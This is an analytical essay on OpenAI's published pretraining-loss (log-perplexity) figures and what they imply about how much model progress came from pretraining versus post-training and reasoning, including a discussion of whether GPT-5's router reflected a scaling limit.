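For more than a year after the launch, outsiders could only estimate how much OpenAI's pretraining had improved. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published measurements of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. A tester shows a base model some text it has not seen, notes the probability p that it gave to each correct next token, and averages the results:

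log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

In Raschka's example, the model reads "I really like" and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists OpenAI's figures, where lower is better, as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These figures mean that the models typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

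These figures don't depend on the router or the effort setting. They don't depend on reinforcement learning either, as Anthropic's chief science officer says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). OpenAI says that a chain of thought does not lower the loss.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to 13 OpenAI models and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads OpenAI's perplexity chart as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with the larger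 GPT-4.5 as the exception.

If he is right, the critics of August 2025 were correct about GPT-5's base model, which predicted text about as well as one from March 2023, but wrong to infer that the finished product could not be much better. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. These scores are apparently from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The comparison holds pretraining about as steady as public data allow, but it can't show how much of the 22-point difference came from reinforcement learning and how much from thinking time.

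The rate of progress supports the same conclusion. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments begun in 2024 and continued since, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that the best scores on the index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. OpenAI's models accounted for the change, and Anthropic's scores accelerated by a similar factor only in late 2025. OpenAI's scores therefore accelerated during the years when its pretraining hardly improved.

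Pretraining has contributed more to progress in open-weight models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among open-weight reasoning models with equally good base models, scores rose 52% as fast as the overall trend, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. This suggests that about half of the progress came from better base models. Ivanov doubts that this share applies to companies like OpenAI, and on Mowshowitz's reading it would be much too high for OpenAI before 2026.

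The chart may be unreliable. OpenAI measured its models on code from its own codebase, so a base model that had seen more code in pretraining could score better without improving at anything else. Mowshowitz reports that the test set is small. He also reports that Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens, and the chart may not correct for this. Suppose a passage took 250 tokens under the old system and takes 240 under the new one. If the loss per token rose from 0.91 to 0.94, the total loss for the passage would fall from 227.5 to 225.6. The newer model would look worse per token while predicting the passage slightly better. Models may therefore have improved somewhat in the years when the chart is flat, though probably not by much.

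### New base models in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. It was the company's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-5.5's loss is close to that of GPT-4.5, which is fourteen months older. Mowshowitz thinks the improvement began slightly earlier, with GPT-5.3, so OpenAI may have found ways to improve its old base before replacing it.

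Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reported that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman called GPT-5.5 a "faster, sharper thinker for fewer tokens" than GPT-5.4. A gain from pretraining could look like this to a user, because a better base model may need fewer steps to reach the same answer. The company can use that gain to raise scores, shorten waits or do some of each. A test that allows unlimited thinking would then not measure part of the new base model's contribution.

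Researchers at METR raised a related possibility on 5 December 2026, that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. This could explain why OpenAI's loss figures broke sharply from their trend this year while general measures of capability did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR presents the idea as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

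GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. Caijing's *GPT6正式发布* (2026) describes its training run as the largest in OpenAI's history, with pretraining on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas. Epoch AI had predicted a year earlier that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. The number of chips is near the top of the range estimated for GPT-4.5, but each newer chip does more computation, so the counts alone understate the increase in compute.

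### Did the router show that pretraining had hit a limit?

Soon after the GPT-5 launch, Aiden Chaoyang He, an AI researcher and co-founder of TensorOpera, argued in a post that Goldman quoted in Fortune that OpenAI "lacks the ability to train a super-large model" and had to resort to a router. This argument holds only if OpenAI wanted one very large model, could not build it, and used the router as a substitute.

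Some evidence suggests that OpenAI was struggling with pretraining. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong commenter gw (2026) calls it common knowledge that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years before the spring of 2026. SemiAnalysis wrote in July 2026 that the company had overcome its pretraining problems, implying that it had some. OpenAI did train a model that was extremely large for its time, and sold access to it for $150 per million output tokens. But in 2025 it apparently could not give a model of that size GPT-5's post-training and then serve it to hundreds of millions of people.

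The last step of He's argument is the weakest. A company with a very large model does have a reason to use a router, because the more an answer costs, the more the company saves by sending easy questions to a cheaper model. But on 12 February 2025, two weeks before GPT-4.5 came out, Altman had already promised a system that would decide when to think, and gave the confusing menu of models as the reason. OpenAI may have known by then that GPT-4.5 would disappoint, so the date doesn't rule out He's explanation.

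The router's removal is a better test of whether it stood in for a large model. If it did, OpenAI should have kept it until such a model was available. Free users lost the router in December 2025, before the new base models arrived. Subscribers lost it on 14 September 2026, eleven days after GPT-6 Astra's release, but the timing does little to support He's view because the default model on the Plus plan that day was still GPT-5.6 Sol. When GPT-6 reached ChatGPT weeks later, OpenAI reserved Astra for the most expensive reasoning option, so having a very large model did not lead it to serve a single model to everyone.

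Jiaxuan You, the routing researcher at Illinois, told Goldman that the capacity of single models had visibly been saturating over the past year, and that chip memory meant the next model could not be ten times bigger. The loss chart supports his claim of saturation for OpenAI's base models in that period, but not for its finished models, whose scores were rising faster than before. It also shows that the flat stretch ended. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of its 2026 models, so they don't show whether he was right about memory.

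The limit on pretraining looks more like a delay. According to gw, Brockman described GPT-5.5 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw argues that the sudden fall in loss is what one would expect if OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems and then applied a backlog of improvements. Outside estimates put large training runs at three to four months, so the five or six months between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 would have left time for another. gw considers this the leading explanation but does not insist that it is true.

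He told Goldman something milder than his post, that scaling laws, the observed tendency of models to improve with more data and compute, still hold in theory, and that development would "spiral" between routing among specialised models and merging them into one. Robert Nishihara, co-founder of the AI company Anyscale, gave a reason for routing that is unrelated to any limit on scaling, which is that a company can upgrade one part of such a system at a time without retraining the whole.

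### Was GPT-5 a test of pretraining at all?

The opposite argument is that GPT-5 provides little evidence about pretraining because its training run was no larger than GPT-4.5's. That size comparison depends on an outside estimate, but several kinds of evidence now support it. Epoch AI reasoned from OpenAI's budget and timetable, SemiAnalysis relied on its own information about the models' ancestry, and OpenAI's loss figures show that base models in late 2025 were little better than GPT-4.

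The critics' reply that OpenAI would have built a larger model if it had thought one worth the money is weaker than it seems, because OpenAI would have made the same choice even if pretraining had still been improving models as much as before. In Epoch AI's illustration, tripling a $200 million pretraining run costs another $400 million, while tripling $2 million of post-training costs another $4 million. If the two bring equal gains, post-training achieves them for a hundredth of the money.

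The advantage could not last, so the argument can be tested. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, spending would grow from $2 million to $200 million in eight months, after which further growth would cost as much as growth in pretraining. Epoch AI therefore expected developers to return to scaling pretraining within about a year of September 2025. GPT-5.5 arrived seven months after that date, and GPT-6 Astra almost twelve months after it. OpenAI made its largest training run ever in 2026, which it would not have done if it had found larger pretraining worthless.

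The people who make this argument still have to account for GPT-4.5, a larger run that few users loved. It is better evidence for the critics than GPT-5. But it supports only the limited claim that ten times the pretraining compute, without reasoning training, produced an improvement that matched the trend and that most people did not think was worth the price. OpenAI had not yet combined a base model of that quality with the post-training that made GPT-5 better than o3. GPT-5.5 appears to have been its first model to do so.
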